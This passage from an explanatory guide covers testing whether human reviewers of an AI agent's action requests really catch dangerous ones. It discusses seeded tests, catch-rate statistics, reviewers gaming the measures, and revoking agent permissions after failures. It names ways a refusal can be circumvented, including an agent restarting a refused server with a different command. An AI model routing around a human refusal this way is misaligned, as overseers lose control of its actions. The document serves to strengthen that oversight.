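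It takes longer to show that a reviewer is good. Catching all ten tests supports a catch rate of at least 74%, and a reviewer would have to catch 29 in a row to support 90%. Catching five out of ten is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. At two tests a month, ten tests take five months, so an operator may want to test ten engineers once each in the same week. That measures only the team's average, which could hide the fact that five engineers are careful and five never look.

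The tests also affect the performance they measure. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the operator adds one dangerous test request for every 100 real ones, reviewers see 11 times as many dangerous requests as they would without the tests. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the tests will probably improve the team's performance. That is a good reason to continue them, but it also means that the results shouldn't be assumed to hold for an untested team.

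### Whether a refusal stops the action

A reviewer may read every request and still be unable to stop the agent. To check whether refusals work, the operator can take every refusal from the past three months and search the system's logs for the same effect on the same target within a day of the refusal. Suppose engineers refused 40 restarts and nine of those servers restarted anyway. In some cases the engineer may have seen new evidence and agreed to a second request. In others a manager may have overruled the engineer, the gate may have approved the request when it timed out, or the agent may have restarted the server with a different command.

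If managers reverse most refusals, they are making the decisions, so the operator should apply the reading-time and attention tests to them instead.

If nobody has refused anything, the operator can have the agent request a harmless restart on a test server, ask the engineer to refuse it, and see whether the server keeps running. This tests whether the software blocks a refused action, but not whether engineers feel social pressure to approve. To learn about that pressure, the operator can use an anonymous survey to ask engineers whether they have approved an action they wanted to refuse, and what they thought would happen if they refused.

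### Gaming and surveillance

Once reviewers know how the company measures them, some will satisfy the measure instead of doing the work. If the company flags approvals made in under 23 seconds, they can wait 25. If it records whether they opened the evidence, they can open it without reading it, and if it expects some refusals, they can refuse a few restarts at random. Seeded tests are harder to fake, but engineers may learn that the tests always arrive on Tuesdays or involve a server that doesn't exist, and they may warn one another.

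The operator can detect some cheating by comparing measures. If a team catches 80% of seeded tests but re-examination of real requests suggests a catch rate of 20%, the engineers may have learned to recognise the tests. Someone outside the team should then write new ones. Managers can also cheat by setting tests that nobody could fail.

These measures also monitor staff closely, down to which links an engineer opened and when. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The law may require less elsewhere, but engineers who expect the results to count against them have more reason to game the tests and to keep quiet about being overloaded.

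A company can avoid much of this by telling staff in advance that tests will happen, deleting individual records after a few months and reporting results by shift instead of by name. Results by shift could show, for example, that night-time approvals take four seconds, without identifying anyone on a large team. But they can also hide one careless engineer among several careful ones. It seems reasonable to show engineers their own results, and to look at a named person's record only if that person has failed repeatedly while their workload was manageable.

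### After a failed test

One missed test is weak evidence that nobody is checking, since even a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous requests will miss some. The operator could instead act when a reviewer misses at least two of three tests. A reviewer with a 90% catch rate would do that only 3% of the time, and one with a 20% catch rate would do it 90% of the time. A deletion without any approval can't be explained by a careful reviewer's bad luck, so the operator should block the agent's access as soon as the match shows one, then look for the explanation.

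When human review fails, the agent should lose permission to take the kinds of action that depended on it. The agent can still investigate and propose repairs, and the prepared protective actions can stay enabled. Engineers then have to run the repairs themselves, which takes longer. This safeguard helps only if they don't simply paste in the agent's command, so they should write down the cause they suspect before they see the agent's proposal.

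The actions approved since the last successful test also need to be reviewed again. Suppose reviewers handled 2,000 requests in that time and 1% were wrong. If they caught no more than 26% of the 20 wrong requests, about 15 or more went ahead. The second review should start with actions that can still be undone. For example, a hosting company that keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours should check yesterday's deletions before last month's restarts.

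If the reviewers had too many requests, the operator has to reduce the load before restoring the agent's permission. AWS recommends regularly checking approval records for signs of fatigue and adjusting which actions need approval. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll-software company, adopted its automated reviewer because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. An automated reviewer can reduce the number of requests people have to review, but no person has checked the actions it allows.

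A lighter load won't help if the engineers' real problem was that they couldn't see the request count, so the operator should test the reviewers again before the agent resumes repairs. In the payment example, passing four realistic tests in a row would be just enough to show, at 95% confidence, that waiting 15 minutes for these reviewers is worthwhile.
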